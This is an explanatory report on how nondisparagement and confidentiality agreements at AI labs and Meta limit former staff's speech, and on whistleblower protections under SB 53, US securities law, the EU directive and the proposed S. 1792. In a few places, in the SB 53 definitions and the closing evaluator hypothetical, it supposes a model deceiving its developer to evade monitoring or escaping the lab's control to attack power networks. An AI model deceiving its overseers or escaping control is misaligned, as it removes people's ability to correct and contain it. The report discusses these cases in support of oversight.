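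*Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, an online discussion, recorded which former staff said they were free to speak, to help identify those who might be bound by nondisparagement agreements. If everyone who is free says so, silence suggests that a person is bound. This inference is unreliable, though, because some people will be silent only because they never saw the question.

### Two people who faced the same choice

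Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's wealth. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, by June 2024 he was publicly accusing OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do anything a human brain can. That accusation reveals no secrets, but it would have broken the agreement if he had signed it.

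Even after refusing to sign a nondisparagement agreement, Kokotajlo was not free to say everything he knew, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him.

Jacob Hilton, another researcher, had left about a year earlier and did sign the agreement. He later said he signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. Kokotajlo and Hilton had responded differently to the same threat, but both were worried enough about the labs' secrecy to sign the open letter *A Right to Warn* in June 2024. The agreement therefore silenced at least one person who later raised concerns publicly.

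### Altman's reply

OpenAI told Piper that it would not take anyone's equity for refusing to sign. Asked whether this was a new policy, a spokesperson answered only that "this statement reflects reality", according to a message quoted in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. Several former employees told Piper that the policy would be a big change.

The day after the first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they signed. He admitted that the exit papers had mentioned that equity could be cancelled, which he called embarrassing, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* presents this statement alongside Vox's follow-up, which described leaked company documents.

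Those documents made Altman's account harder to accept. They included the founding papers of the company that held the staff's equity, which Altman had signed in April 2023. These papers gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back from former employees or stop them from selling it. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove he knew about these powers. But OpenAI had written the threat into the rules governing the equity itself, so it was more than a stray paragraph in an exit form.

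Altman's promise also did not cover OpenAI's power to stop people from selling their shares. If OpenAI never let someone sell, that person might be no better off than if it had cancelled their shares.

### The release of May 2024

Later that month OpenAI began contacting former employees who had signed its standard exit agreement. It told them it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promise not to criticise the company.

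The emails varied. One released its recipient from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". A non-solicitation provision is a promise not to recruit former colleagues. Someone who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit, recalled that their exit agreement contained no threat to equity because they had none.

The release did not cover *mutual* agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the departing employee. The Vox reporter later wrote that, apart from people with these agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not received a release email. She named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, as one of the exceptions, and thought Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI, probably were too.

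OpenAI had some reason to treat mutual nondisparagement agreements differently. If it had released Sutskever without being released in return, he could have criticised the company while it remained unable to answer. But senior employees are more likely to negotiate mutual agreements, and they often know the most about how a company makes decisions.

### How an unused threat can silence people

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, former employees may have kept quiet for fear of losing theirs. The absence of cancellations could mean that OpenAI would never have used this power, or that the threat deterred nearly everyone from testing it.

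Former employees also had no way of knowing that OpenAI would not carry out the threat. Altman gave his assurance only after the terms became public, and until then the agreement itself was the best evidence of what OpenAI might do.

A nondisparagement clause can deter people from speaking even if a court would refuse to enforce it. One contributor to *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* argued that OpenAI's agreement was completely unenforceable, because contract law generally doesn't let one side surprise the other with new terms and give nothing in return. The contributor had not seen the contracts or researched California law. Even if the argument was right, an employee with a week to decide would have risked most of her wealth by relying on it.

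In another invented example, which combines these risks, our researcher has left the lab with $750,000 in vested shares and wants to criticise it. If the lab takes action against her, she will spend $100,000 on lawyers whether she wins or loses.

| Terms | Chance that the lab takes action | Chance that she then loses her shares | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid clause | 20% | 100% | $170,000 |
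| Clause that is probably void | 20% | 10% | $35,000 |
| Valid clause that the lab promises not to enforce | 2% | 100% | $17,000 |
| No clause | 0% | 0% | $0 |

If a former employee learns that her nondisparagement clause is probably void, her expected loss from speaking falls by about four-fifths. Most of the remaining loss is the cost of proving that the clause is void. Her expected loss may be even lower, because a lab is less likely to sue if it expects to lose, but she may also dread a lawsuit for reasons other than money.

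The third row depends on how much she trusts the lab. She may put the chance that it will break its promise at 2%, while a colleague who has fallen out with the managers may put it at 15%. Critics, who most need such promises, are likely to trust them least.

### Did people speak once they could?

The release offers a rough test of how much criticism the agreement had suppressed. If it had suppressed a great deal, we would expect to hear much of it soon afterwards. Some former staff came forward in June, but the Vox reporter said that the overwhelming majority of those who received an email made no immediate public comment.

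Many of the former employees who stayed quiet after OpenAI released them from their nondisparagement agreements may have had no serious complaints. Others may have stayed quiet because of their confidentiality agreements or because they worked for a company that did business with OpenAI. Many still owned OpenAI equity, which might lose value if they criticised the company. For these people, the nondisparagement agreement was only one of several reasons for silence, so removing it wasn't enough to get them to speak.

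The people who did speak also don't clearly show the agreements' effect. Kokotajlo had never signed, and the resignations of Sutskever and Jan Leike that May had made OpenAI's safety record a major news story, which might have encouraged people to speak anyway. It would be more informative to compare what the released employees and similar people who had never signed said over the same several years.

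The change may matter more to people who left later. Jacob Coxon, for example, still owned OpenAI equity when he criticised the company in 2026. If he had been subject to exit terms like those of early 2024, he could have lost all of it.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban

OpenAI staff encountered a ban on criticising the company when they left, but some Google DeepMind staff in London had to accept one to get the job. The Washington Post examined one of the DeepMind contracts and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The contract barred the employee from criticising Google even after leaving and set no end date for the ban, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026).

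The dispute began after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October 2026 over Google's growing involvement in military AI. Liguori told the BBC that she was barred in principle from criticising Google for life, but had decided to speak anyway. Other British employees then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Dozens of them joined an internal discussion, and some referred to George Orwell's *1984*.

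Some of these employees had apparently forgotten about the clause or never noticed it. If so, it can't have kept them quiet before October. They may feel less free to speak now that they know about it, so the public dispute makes it more important for Google to deal with the clause.

A Google executive told staff that the company doesn't apply its ban on criticism to former employees, and new contracts no longer extend the ban beyond the end of the job. This change would not by itself lift a ban on criticism by current employees. A spokesperson also said that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

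Existing staff want Google to delete the clause from their contracts too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one who argued that if Google can't enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Other reasons are possible, since companies often copy clauses from old contracts without thinking about them, and amending hundreds of agreements takes some work. But Google now knows about this clause and says it has no plans to use it against people who have left, so it would lose very little by deleting it.

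An executive's assurance is weaker than a change to the contract, because the next executive may not feel bound by it. OpenAI sent its former employees individual written releases, which they could show a court. Google could do the same without renegotiating any contracts. Until it does, its staff have to judge for themselves how far British law would protect them, since it covers some disclosures in the public interest but not every criticism.

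Liguori's decision shows that the ban doesn't stop everyone. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that the Google clause threatens vested shares, so people who break it may lose much less than they would have at OpenAI. It is not publicly known how many DeepMind employees have such a clause, or how many have kept quiet because of it.

### Anthropic's earlier agreements

Anthropic faced questions about similar terms in 2024. In July, Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that the company had routinely included nondisparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said it had never tied them to vested equity and had started removing them because they conflicted with its mission.

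McCandlish added that people who had already signed could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. This helps outsiders more than a promise not to sue would alone, because a former employee can at least explain why she won't comment. But she would still have to decide what counts as a safety concern. If she accused the company of rushing its launches to please investors, for example, she might worry that its lawyers would call that a business criticism.

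### When Meta enforced its agreement

Companies sometimes enforce these agreements. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, has been in a legal dispute with Facebook's parent company, Meta, since she published a memoir in March 2025. She was not a safety researcher, but Meta also develops AI, and the clause she signed resembles the ones at the labs. Much of the following account comes from Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026), which opened her lawsuit against Meta, so it gives her side.

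Facebook dismissed Wynn-Williams in August 2017, and she signed a severance agreement two weeks later. She says she had no real choice because she was still ill after a difficult birth, needed the company's health insurance for her family, and could claim back more than $300,000 of business expenses only if she signed. Meta describes the agreement as voluntary and says she accepted a payout of $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

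In the agreement, she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its staff, its products, its finances or her departure. An exception allowed her to give honest opinions in later jobs, but only if they were "not disparaging". Meta promised in return not to disparage her, which was a smaller concession than hers because she gave up the right to criticise one of the world's largest companies.

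Wynn-Williams says the clause stopped her from speaking fully in public for years, until Meta's announcements changed her mind. In 2018 the company said it would no longer force people into *arbitration*, a private alternative to court, over sexual harassment claims. In 2022 it told shareholders that it didn't require staff to sign nondisparagement clauses that would stop them from discussing workplace conduct. She reported Meta to the US financial regulator in April 2024 and agreed that year to publish her memoir, *Careless People*.

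She may have read more into these announcements than they promised. The 2022 statement was about employment agreements, but hers was a severance agreement. Her book also covered the company's dealings with China, which are not obviously "workplace conduct". A court may still decide that she was entitled to rely on what Meta had said. In the meantime, her experience gives DeepMind staff a reason to want their contracts changed rather than trust a general statement about enforcement.

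Meta began arbitration on the day the book came out. A day later, an emergency arbitrator temporarily ordered Wynn-Williams not to make disparaging comments about the company, as Duffy reported for CNN. Wynn-Williams says that the arbitrator ruled without hearing her side, and that Meta had avoided the contact details it normally used for her. The arbitrator couldn't stop the book because the publisher had never signed the agreement.

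The order did not keep Sarah Wynn-Williams's criticisms from reaching readers. Her book, *Careless People*, went to number one after Meta obtained the order, according to The Next Web's *Sarah Wynn-Williams sues Meta over efforts to keep her quiet* (2026). No one can know how well the book would have sold without the order, but the dispute gave newspapers another reason to write about it.

The order has been much more effective against Wynn-Williams herself. In her lawsuit, she says Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach (Ortutay 2026, *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*). At that rate, sixteen breaches would cost her more than the entire payout. She alleges that the company sent people to watch and photograph her at public events. She also says Meta objected even to her silent appearance on a literary festival panel, because the other panellists were critics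 of the company. Meta replied that the book is "divorced from reality" and that she is using the courts to sell copies.

Part of her difficulty is that she is unsure what the order forbids. It bans her from promoting the book, and she says that Meta treats almost any public appearance as promotion. She continued to speak about AI and digital warfare but avoided mentioning Meta. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a November 2026 essay in which she wrote, "So many times I go to say something and just... stop," and described rehearsing her sentences and worrying about which word would bring the next legal letter.

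A vague nondisparagement agreement can suppress more speech than its wording requires. If a former safety researcher can't tell whether saying "AI companies test too little" counts as criticism of her old lab, she may decide not to talk about testing at all.

Companies might prefer not to enforce these clauses because a lawsuit draws publicity to the criticism, while a private threat doesn't. We should therefore expect enforcement to be rare even if the clauses silence many people. A few well-known cases are enough to make the threat believable, including to staff at other companies, who can also read about the $50,000.

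### Protecting secrets without banning criticism

Labs have good reasons to keep some information private. A rival that obtained a trained model's files could copy years of work, and a criminal could exploit a description of an unfixed security flaw. A safety team may also hold dangerous material, such as weapon-making instructions it got a model to produce. AI companies rely heavily on trade secret lawsuits because other legal protection for their technology is relatively weak and competition for engineers is fierce, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

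Insiders can also pose a real danger. In 2026, prosecutors accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. A ban on criticism would not prevent that sort of spying, because someone can sell secrets to a competitor without criticizing the company.

The table shows what the two kinds of agreement typically forbid, leaving aside any legal exceptions.

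| What a former researcher might say | Confidentiality agreement | Broad nondisparagement agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "The lab's published safety report is poor." | Allowed | Forbidden |
| "The lab should stop training larger models." | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| "The lab skipped a safety test before its last launch." | Forbidden if the fact is private | Forbidden |
| "The lab's new training method works like this." | Forbidden if the method is private | Allowed if said without criticism |

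A lab that drops its nondisparagement clause can still protect its secrets, because the confidentiality agreement covers them. It does lose one way to prevent unfair criticism from former employees, who can be wrong about a risk or may not know why managers made a decision. But the lab can answer them publicly, and it can sue for defamation if false statements damage it, whereas a nondisparagement clause forbids true statements too.

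Even without the nondisparagement clause, the researcher could not make the third statement in the table, which is the most useful one to a regulator. Broad confidentiality agreements may therefore do more harm than nondisparagement agreements, even though they attract less criticism. If an agreement makes everything she learned at work confidential, she can give her general opinion of the lab but not the evidence for it, so listeners have little reason to believe her.

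A narrower agreement could list what the lab needs to protect, such as model files, unpublished training methods, security flaws and users' data. It could also state that the researcher may criticise the company using public information, tell people that she has signed an agreement, and take private evidence of danger to a regulator. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a failed safety test whose result might reveal how to misuse the model. The researcher could report the full result to the regulator and say publicly only that the model had failed.

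Some companies may still want to pay a departing employee to settle a dispute quietly, and a limited nondisparagement agreement could achieve that. For instance, she might agree not to discuss the circumstances of her dismissal for two years but remain free to criticise the company's later decisions.

Researchers have more bargaining power before they join a lab than when they leave. A recruit with offers from three labs can ask to see the exit agreement and go elsewhere if she dislikes it. Someone who has just lost her job and has seven days to sign or lose most of her savings is in no position to negotiate. Labs could give every applicant a copy of the exit agreement, which would also make its terms much harder to keep secret.

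## What do the law and company policies protect today?

A researcher with no power to negotiate her contract may still have some legal protection. Some laws override parts of the agreements she signs, and others forbid her employer from punishing her for certain kinds of reports. But the United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI companies. Employees of these companies depend on a 2025 California law, older laws written for other purposes, and their employers' promises.

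The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, regulates the companies that train the most powerful models. Staff there can also use the state's general whistleblower law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, protects people at publicly traded companies. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, prohibits obstructing reports to the agency. European Union member countries apply the EU's Whistleblower Directive through their own laws. The table also includes the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, or S. 1792, which is only a bill.

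| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | What a victim of retaliation can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Lab employees responsible for the most serious safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | A court order against the retaliation, and legal fees |
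| California's general law | Employees in any industry | A breach of the law | Government agencies, or people in the company who can deal with it | Compensation for lost pay and distress |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of public companies and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders, or a breach of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, or a manager | The job back, and compensation |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone with relevant information | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC | Nothing directly, but the SEC can act against the company |
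| EU Whistleblower Directive | Most kinds of worker, including contractors and trainees | A breach of EU law in certain areas, including the AI Act | The employer, the authorities, and sometimes the public | Compensation under national law |
| S. 1792 (not yet law) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law, a poor response to a serious danger, or weak security | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager | The job back, double back pay, and damages |

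All of these laws protect whistleblowing much better than dissent. A researcher who thinks her lab should stop training larger models, but knows of no specific danger or broken rule, gets little protection from any of them.

### Who counts as a safety employee in California?

SB 53 protects an "employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

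A researcher who tests models for deception clearly qualifies. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have. It is harder to classify an engineer who builds the software for safety tests but has no say in what happens to the results. Her employer could argue that she isn't responsible for the risk, and she might not find out whether a court agrees until after she has lost her job.

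The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees. Legislators removed contractors from the bill shortly before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists this among several changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) also reports that late amendments reduced the number of people the law protects.

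### What a covered employee can report

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a *catastrophic risk*. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

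These conditions leave out some serious dangers. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below $1 billion unless harm to infrastructure pushed the total much higher. Even a bigger attack might not count if a human hacker directed the model throughout, because the model would be acting under human oversight.

A covered employee may also report a breach of SB 53 itself, without showing that anyone is in danger. The law requires labs with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a lab promises in its framework to run a particular safety test before every launch and managers skip the test, a researcher can report the breach even if she doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

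But the law lets labs decide what to promise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for these frameworks and only requires companies to explain what they do. A lab can therefore reduce what its staff can report by making vaguer promises. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

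### Proving retaliation under SB 53

Employers rarely admit to punishing someone for a report, so it matters who has to prove what. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the lab's action against her, even if it wasn't the main one. The lab must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

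For example, a researcher might have an email in which her manager complains about her report a week before dismissing her. If the lab replies that it dismissed her for mishandling confidential files, it has to show that it would have dismissed her for this even if she had never reported anything, not just that she mishandled them. It could do so by pointing to other people it dismissed for the same mistake. This rule would be very useful to employees in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, if they had made a report that SB 53 protects.

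A court can also order the lab to stop retaliating while the case continues. The researcher only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the law, and the court must consider whether the retaliation might frighten her colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal. Getting back to work quickly is especially valuable to safety researchers because their knowledge soon goes out of date.

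SB 53's financial protections are weaker. A court can award legal fees to an employee who wins, but the law doesn't explicitly allow compensation for lost income or emotional distress, as other Californian whistleblower laws do, according to whistleblower lawyers Ronickher and Rothberg in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). The state can fine a large lab up to $1 million for breaking its safety framework or making false statements, but this fine doesn't apply to retaliation.

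### Older US laws

California's general whistleblower law covers far more people, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law. Gitau and colleagues explain that if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, the state presumes the report was the reason unless the employer shows otherwise. The attorney general's hotline must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

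The general law is less useful when a technology is new, because it may not yet be clear whether a dangerous practice is illegal. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had ruled against Napster, other services were using slightly different technology, and courts at first found some of those services legal. The Supreme Court did not reverse those decisions until 2005.

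SB 53 has made the general whistleblower law more useful by creating new rules whose violations employees can report. An engineer whose work has nothing to do with safety can't use the whistleblower protection in SB 53 itself. But if she discovers that her lab has violated SB 53 by publishing a false statement about catastrophic risk, she can report the violation under the general law.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report fraud against shareholders or breaches of SEC rules. It has long applied to staff at Google's parent company, and it should have applied to Anthropic's staff since the company went public in November 2026. Suppose a public company tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release. An employee who knows that it skipped the tests could report this as possible fraud. If the company had told investors nothing about testing, she would probably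 have no case, although the danger would be the same.

The history of Sarbanes-Oxley shows how much the definition of an employee matters. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators who complained that officials' narrow reading of the law had led to more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases being dismissed. Many of these whistleblowers worked for a public company's private subsidiary rather than for the public company itself. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors. SB 53 excludes contractors, which could cause similar problems.

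### Agreements that discourage reports

SEC Rule 21F-17 makes it unlawful to impede someone from communicating with the SEC. The SEC can object to an agreement's wording alone, without finding an employee whom the agreement silenced. This matters because an employee who is too frightened to report a problem will not bring a case either.

The rule applies only to reports to the SEC, and most safety problems have nothing to do with securities. SB 53 similarly bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it protects only reports to public officials and certain people inside the company. A lab can therefore still make its researchers promise not to criticise it in a newspaper. Writing in Bloomberg Government, Ronickher and Rothberg describe the ban more broadly than the statute does, as covering agreements that would stop employees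 from speaking publicly.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (January 2026) explained that, from August 2, 2026, the Whistleblower Directive would protect people who report breaches of the Act. Before then, the directive protected AI workers only if their report also involved an area such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

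The EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, has accepted anonymous reports through an online tool since November 2025. For more than eight months, a worker could use it to report a breach of the Act without any guarantee that the EU's Whistleblower Directive would protect her if her employer found out.

The directive has some advantages over the US laws. It covers contractors, trainees and people who work for a company's suppliers. Once a worker shows she made a protected report and then suffered harm, her employer has to prove the report wasn't the reason. The directive also overrides confidentiality agreements when a worker has good grounds to think she needed to reveal the information to expose a breach.

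But the directive covers only breaches of the law, so it too may fail to protect someone who reports a danger that the law allows. It also does little for the many frontier researchers who work in California or London. Anyone can send information to the AI Office, but a researcher in San Francisco would probably still need American law to get her job back.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

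The bill in Congress would fill several of these gaps. It would protect independent contractors and current and former employees of AI companies when they report a breach of federal law or a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced model. It would also protect them when they report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has done nothing illegal.

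A whistleblower would need to *reasonably believe* that there was a problem, but she would not have to be right. This is stricter than good faith, which requires only that she be sincere. A researcher would still be protected if she misread a test result that would have misled most experts. If she relied on a rumour to accuse her lab of building a weapon, she would probably not be protected, even if she sincerely believed it.

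Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not cover reports of highly speculative future harms. That could exclude many of the concerns safety researchers care about most. For example, a researcher may think that a training method will produce deceptive models in two years but have only weak evidence from today's models.

Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If it hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue her employer in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice the pay she had lost, and compensation for other losses, including her legal costs. No contract could take away these rights or force her into arbitration first.

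Lab employees receive much of their pay in shares, so the value of double back pay depends heavily on whether a court counts those shares. The researcher in the earlier examples would lose $200,000 in pay and $1.8 million in unvested shares if her lab dismissed her. If a court refused to count the shares and she didn't go back to the job, double back pay would give her $400,000, a fifth of what she had lost. If the court counted all the shares as back pay, she would get $4 million.

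Gitau and colleagues note that courts have treated unvested equity inconsistently, and one recently ruled that stock options are not wages. They want the bill to mention equity. This would most help senior staff, who often know more about a lab's problems and have more shares to lose. It would also give people with weak claims more reason to sue.

### Criticisms of the bill

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but proposed a long list of changes in July 2026. Their main criticism of its wording is that the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" would require a whistleblower to establish both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A lab could add a flimsy safeguard and claim it had responded appropriately. They would prefer to protect any report of a substantial and specific danger, as the law for federal employees already does.

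The requirement for a reasonable belief should reduce this problem, because a researcher would only have to prove that she had good reason to think the safeguard was inadequate. But nobody knows how courts would interpret "reasonable belief", and a researcher deciding whether to risk her job can't wait years for a ruling.

The bill also covers breaches of federal law but not of state law. States have passed most of the rules on frontier AI, so the bill might not protect a researcher who told a federal agency that her lab had broken SB 53. She would have to show that the breach was also a poor response to a serious danger, or rely on California law instead.

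The bill also doesn't clearly protect people who refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Suppose a manager tells a researcher to delete a failed test result before an outside review. The bill could protect her if she reports this to a regulator, but it may not if she simply refuses. Gitau and colleagues would also protect coworkers who help a whistleblower. Without that protection, a coworker who confirms the test result for her might be easier to punish than she is.

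Gitau and colleagues also want a rule, like the SEC's, against agreements that discourage reporting. The bill would make such agreements unenforceable against protected whistleblowers, but companies could still ask people to sign them, and the threat alone might keep staff quiet.

They propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, a significant sum even for a large lab. They also recommend temporary court orders like those in SB 53, so that people can keep their jobs while a case continues. The bill may already provide some of this protection, because it borrows its complaints procedure from an aviation safety law that lets the Department of Labor order an employer to take someone back before the case is over.

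These proposals would also let a foreign worker stay and work in the US for up to two years if she credibly showed that retaliation had put her visa at risk. She could stay longer if her complaint was still undecided. She would not have to win her case first, since a ruling would come far too late for someone with 60 days to find a new sponsor.

Gitau and colleagues' most controversial proposal is probably to protect some public disclosures. A researcher would be protected if she went to a journalist because official channels had failed, because she reasonably believed they would be futile, or because the danger was serious and imminent. They argue that otherwise a whistleblower has to choose between channels that don't work and losing all her protection. But Bullock and Arnold think it sensible to limit reports of danger to officials and people inside the company, because too broad a law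 could help disgruntled employees pass secrets to competitors. A journalist also can't always tell whether a technical detail would help someone misuse a model, whereas a specialist regulator might.

### Will Congress pass it?

The U.S. Senate sent the bill to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions on May 15, 2025. Its sponsors come from both parties, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further progress by June 2026, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen its proposals. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

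In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act that included whistleblower protections, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* explains that these protections would have applied to the whole industry, although most of the draft's other requirements covered only large developers. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, seems to have left the protections out, judging by the criticism in *Congress moves at tech pace*.

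By December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares how the three would test and restrict dangerous models. It doesn't mention any protection for whistleblowers, but it is a short news article and could easily have left out such a clause.

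These bills could still help whistleblowers indirectly. The SAFE AI Act would require developers to meet government safety standards, which would make some dangerous but currently legal practices illegal. Staff could then report those practices under laws that protect only reports of lawbreaking. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The companies couldn't fire these evaluators, who as federal employees would already be protected when they report serious dangers. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 should survive if one of them passes.

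However, whistleblower protection may not be a priority in the negotiations. In September 2026, ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders about the minimum a federal law should contain. They asked for binding standards and independent testing, but listed whistleblower protection among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

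### What the labs promise

SB 53 requires each large lab to have an internal channel through which covered employees can report dangers anonymously. The lab must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on what it is doing about it. It must also share reports with its senior executives and directors at least once a quarter, except that an executive or director accused in a report does not receive that report.

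An employee can use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel if she believes *in good faith* that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has *reasonable cause* to believe it. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel as the law intends and still lose her job if the lab worked out who she was.

OpenAI's policy goes beyond this minimum in some ways. It bans retaliation against staff in general, while SB 53 protects only some of them, and its anonymous line accepts other kinds of complaint. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous models, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report breaches to the executive in charge of the policy. It also promised protection from retaliation and a way to take complaints about that executive to the board.

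Both companies investigate themselves. OpenAI relies on its own compliance and legal staff. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, reports went to the person responsible for making the policy work, who might be embarrassed by a failure. SB 53 doesn't require an outside investigator either. The quarterly reports to directors are a useful check, but directors will mostly see what the company's own investigators have found.

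The labs are hard to compare in more detail because not all of them publish their policies. Gitau and colleagues mention that AIWI runs a campaign asking labs to publish them. This would let job applicants compare employers and would make it embarrassing for a lab to break its own policy.

A lab can usually rewrite an internal policy whenever it likes, and an employee may struggle to enforce it in court. The lab could strengthen the policy by including it in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. If the lab then broke the policy, that could count as a breach of the framework, which the attorney general can punish with a fine of up to $1 million. Staff would also have more reason to believe the policy, because their employer would no longer be the only one able to enforce it.

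### An evaluator who reports a lawful danger

Suppose an evaluator works for a nonprofit that tests a lab's unreleased models. The two organisations have a written agreement, but the lab doesn't pay for the tests. She finds that the newest model could escape the lab's control and shut down power networks, causing well over $1 billion in damage. The lab already lets this model work unsupervised on its computers for days.

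Suppose also that this breaks no US law and that the lab's safety framework sets no stricter rule. The lab has sent the state the risk summaries that SB 53 requires and has not lied to anyone. The evaluator reports the danger to the US Department of Justice. The lab finds out and ends its agreement with the nonprofit, which no longer has any work for her and lets her go.

She would have had more protection if she had made the same report from a different job.

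| Who makes the report | SB 53 | California's general law | S. 1792, if Congress passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher employed by the lab | Protected | Not protected, because nobody broke a law | Probably protected |
| Independent contractor paid by the lab | Not protected | Not protected | Probably protected |
| Employee of the outside nonprofit | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected against the lab |

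S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for her work. The nonprofit pays the evaluator, so the bill might stop it from punishing her for the report. But if the nonprofit let her go because the lab had taken away the work, it could truthfully say so, and the lab would face no penalty because it doesn't pay her.

Sarbanes-Oxley wouldn't protect her either, even if the lab were a public company, because she has not reported fraud. The law can cover a contractor's staff, but a court might not count an unpaid partner as a contractor.

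She might even face a lawsuit, because the access agreement probably required the nonprofit and its staff to keep what they learned confidential. A federal law gives immunity to people who reveal trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't clearly protect someone who reveals them to report a danger that breaks no law.

The evaluator might be better protected if both organisations were in the EU. The lab's failure to reduce a serious risk could breach the AI Act, and the directive would then protect her report. The directive also protects organisations connected with a whistleblower through her work, so the nonprofit might be able to challenge the lab's decision to cut it off.

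Gitau and colleagues propose amending S. 1792 to cover anyone who has access to an unreleased AI system under a written agreement. They would also apply the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence the whistleblower's work through a contract, whether or not it pays her. A lab could then no longer lawfully end the agreement because of her report, although it could still claim it had another reason.

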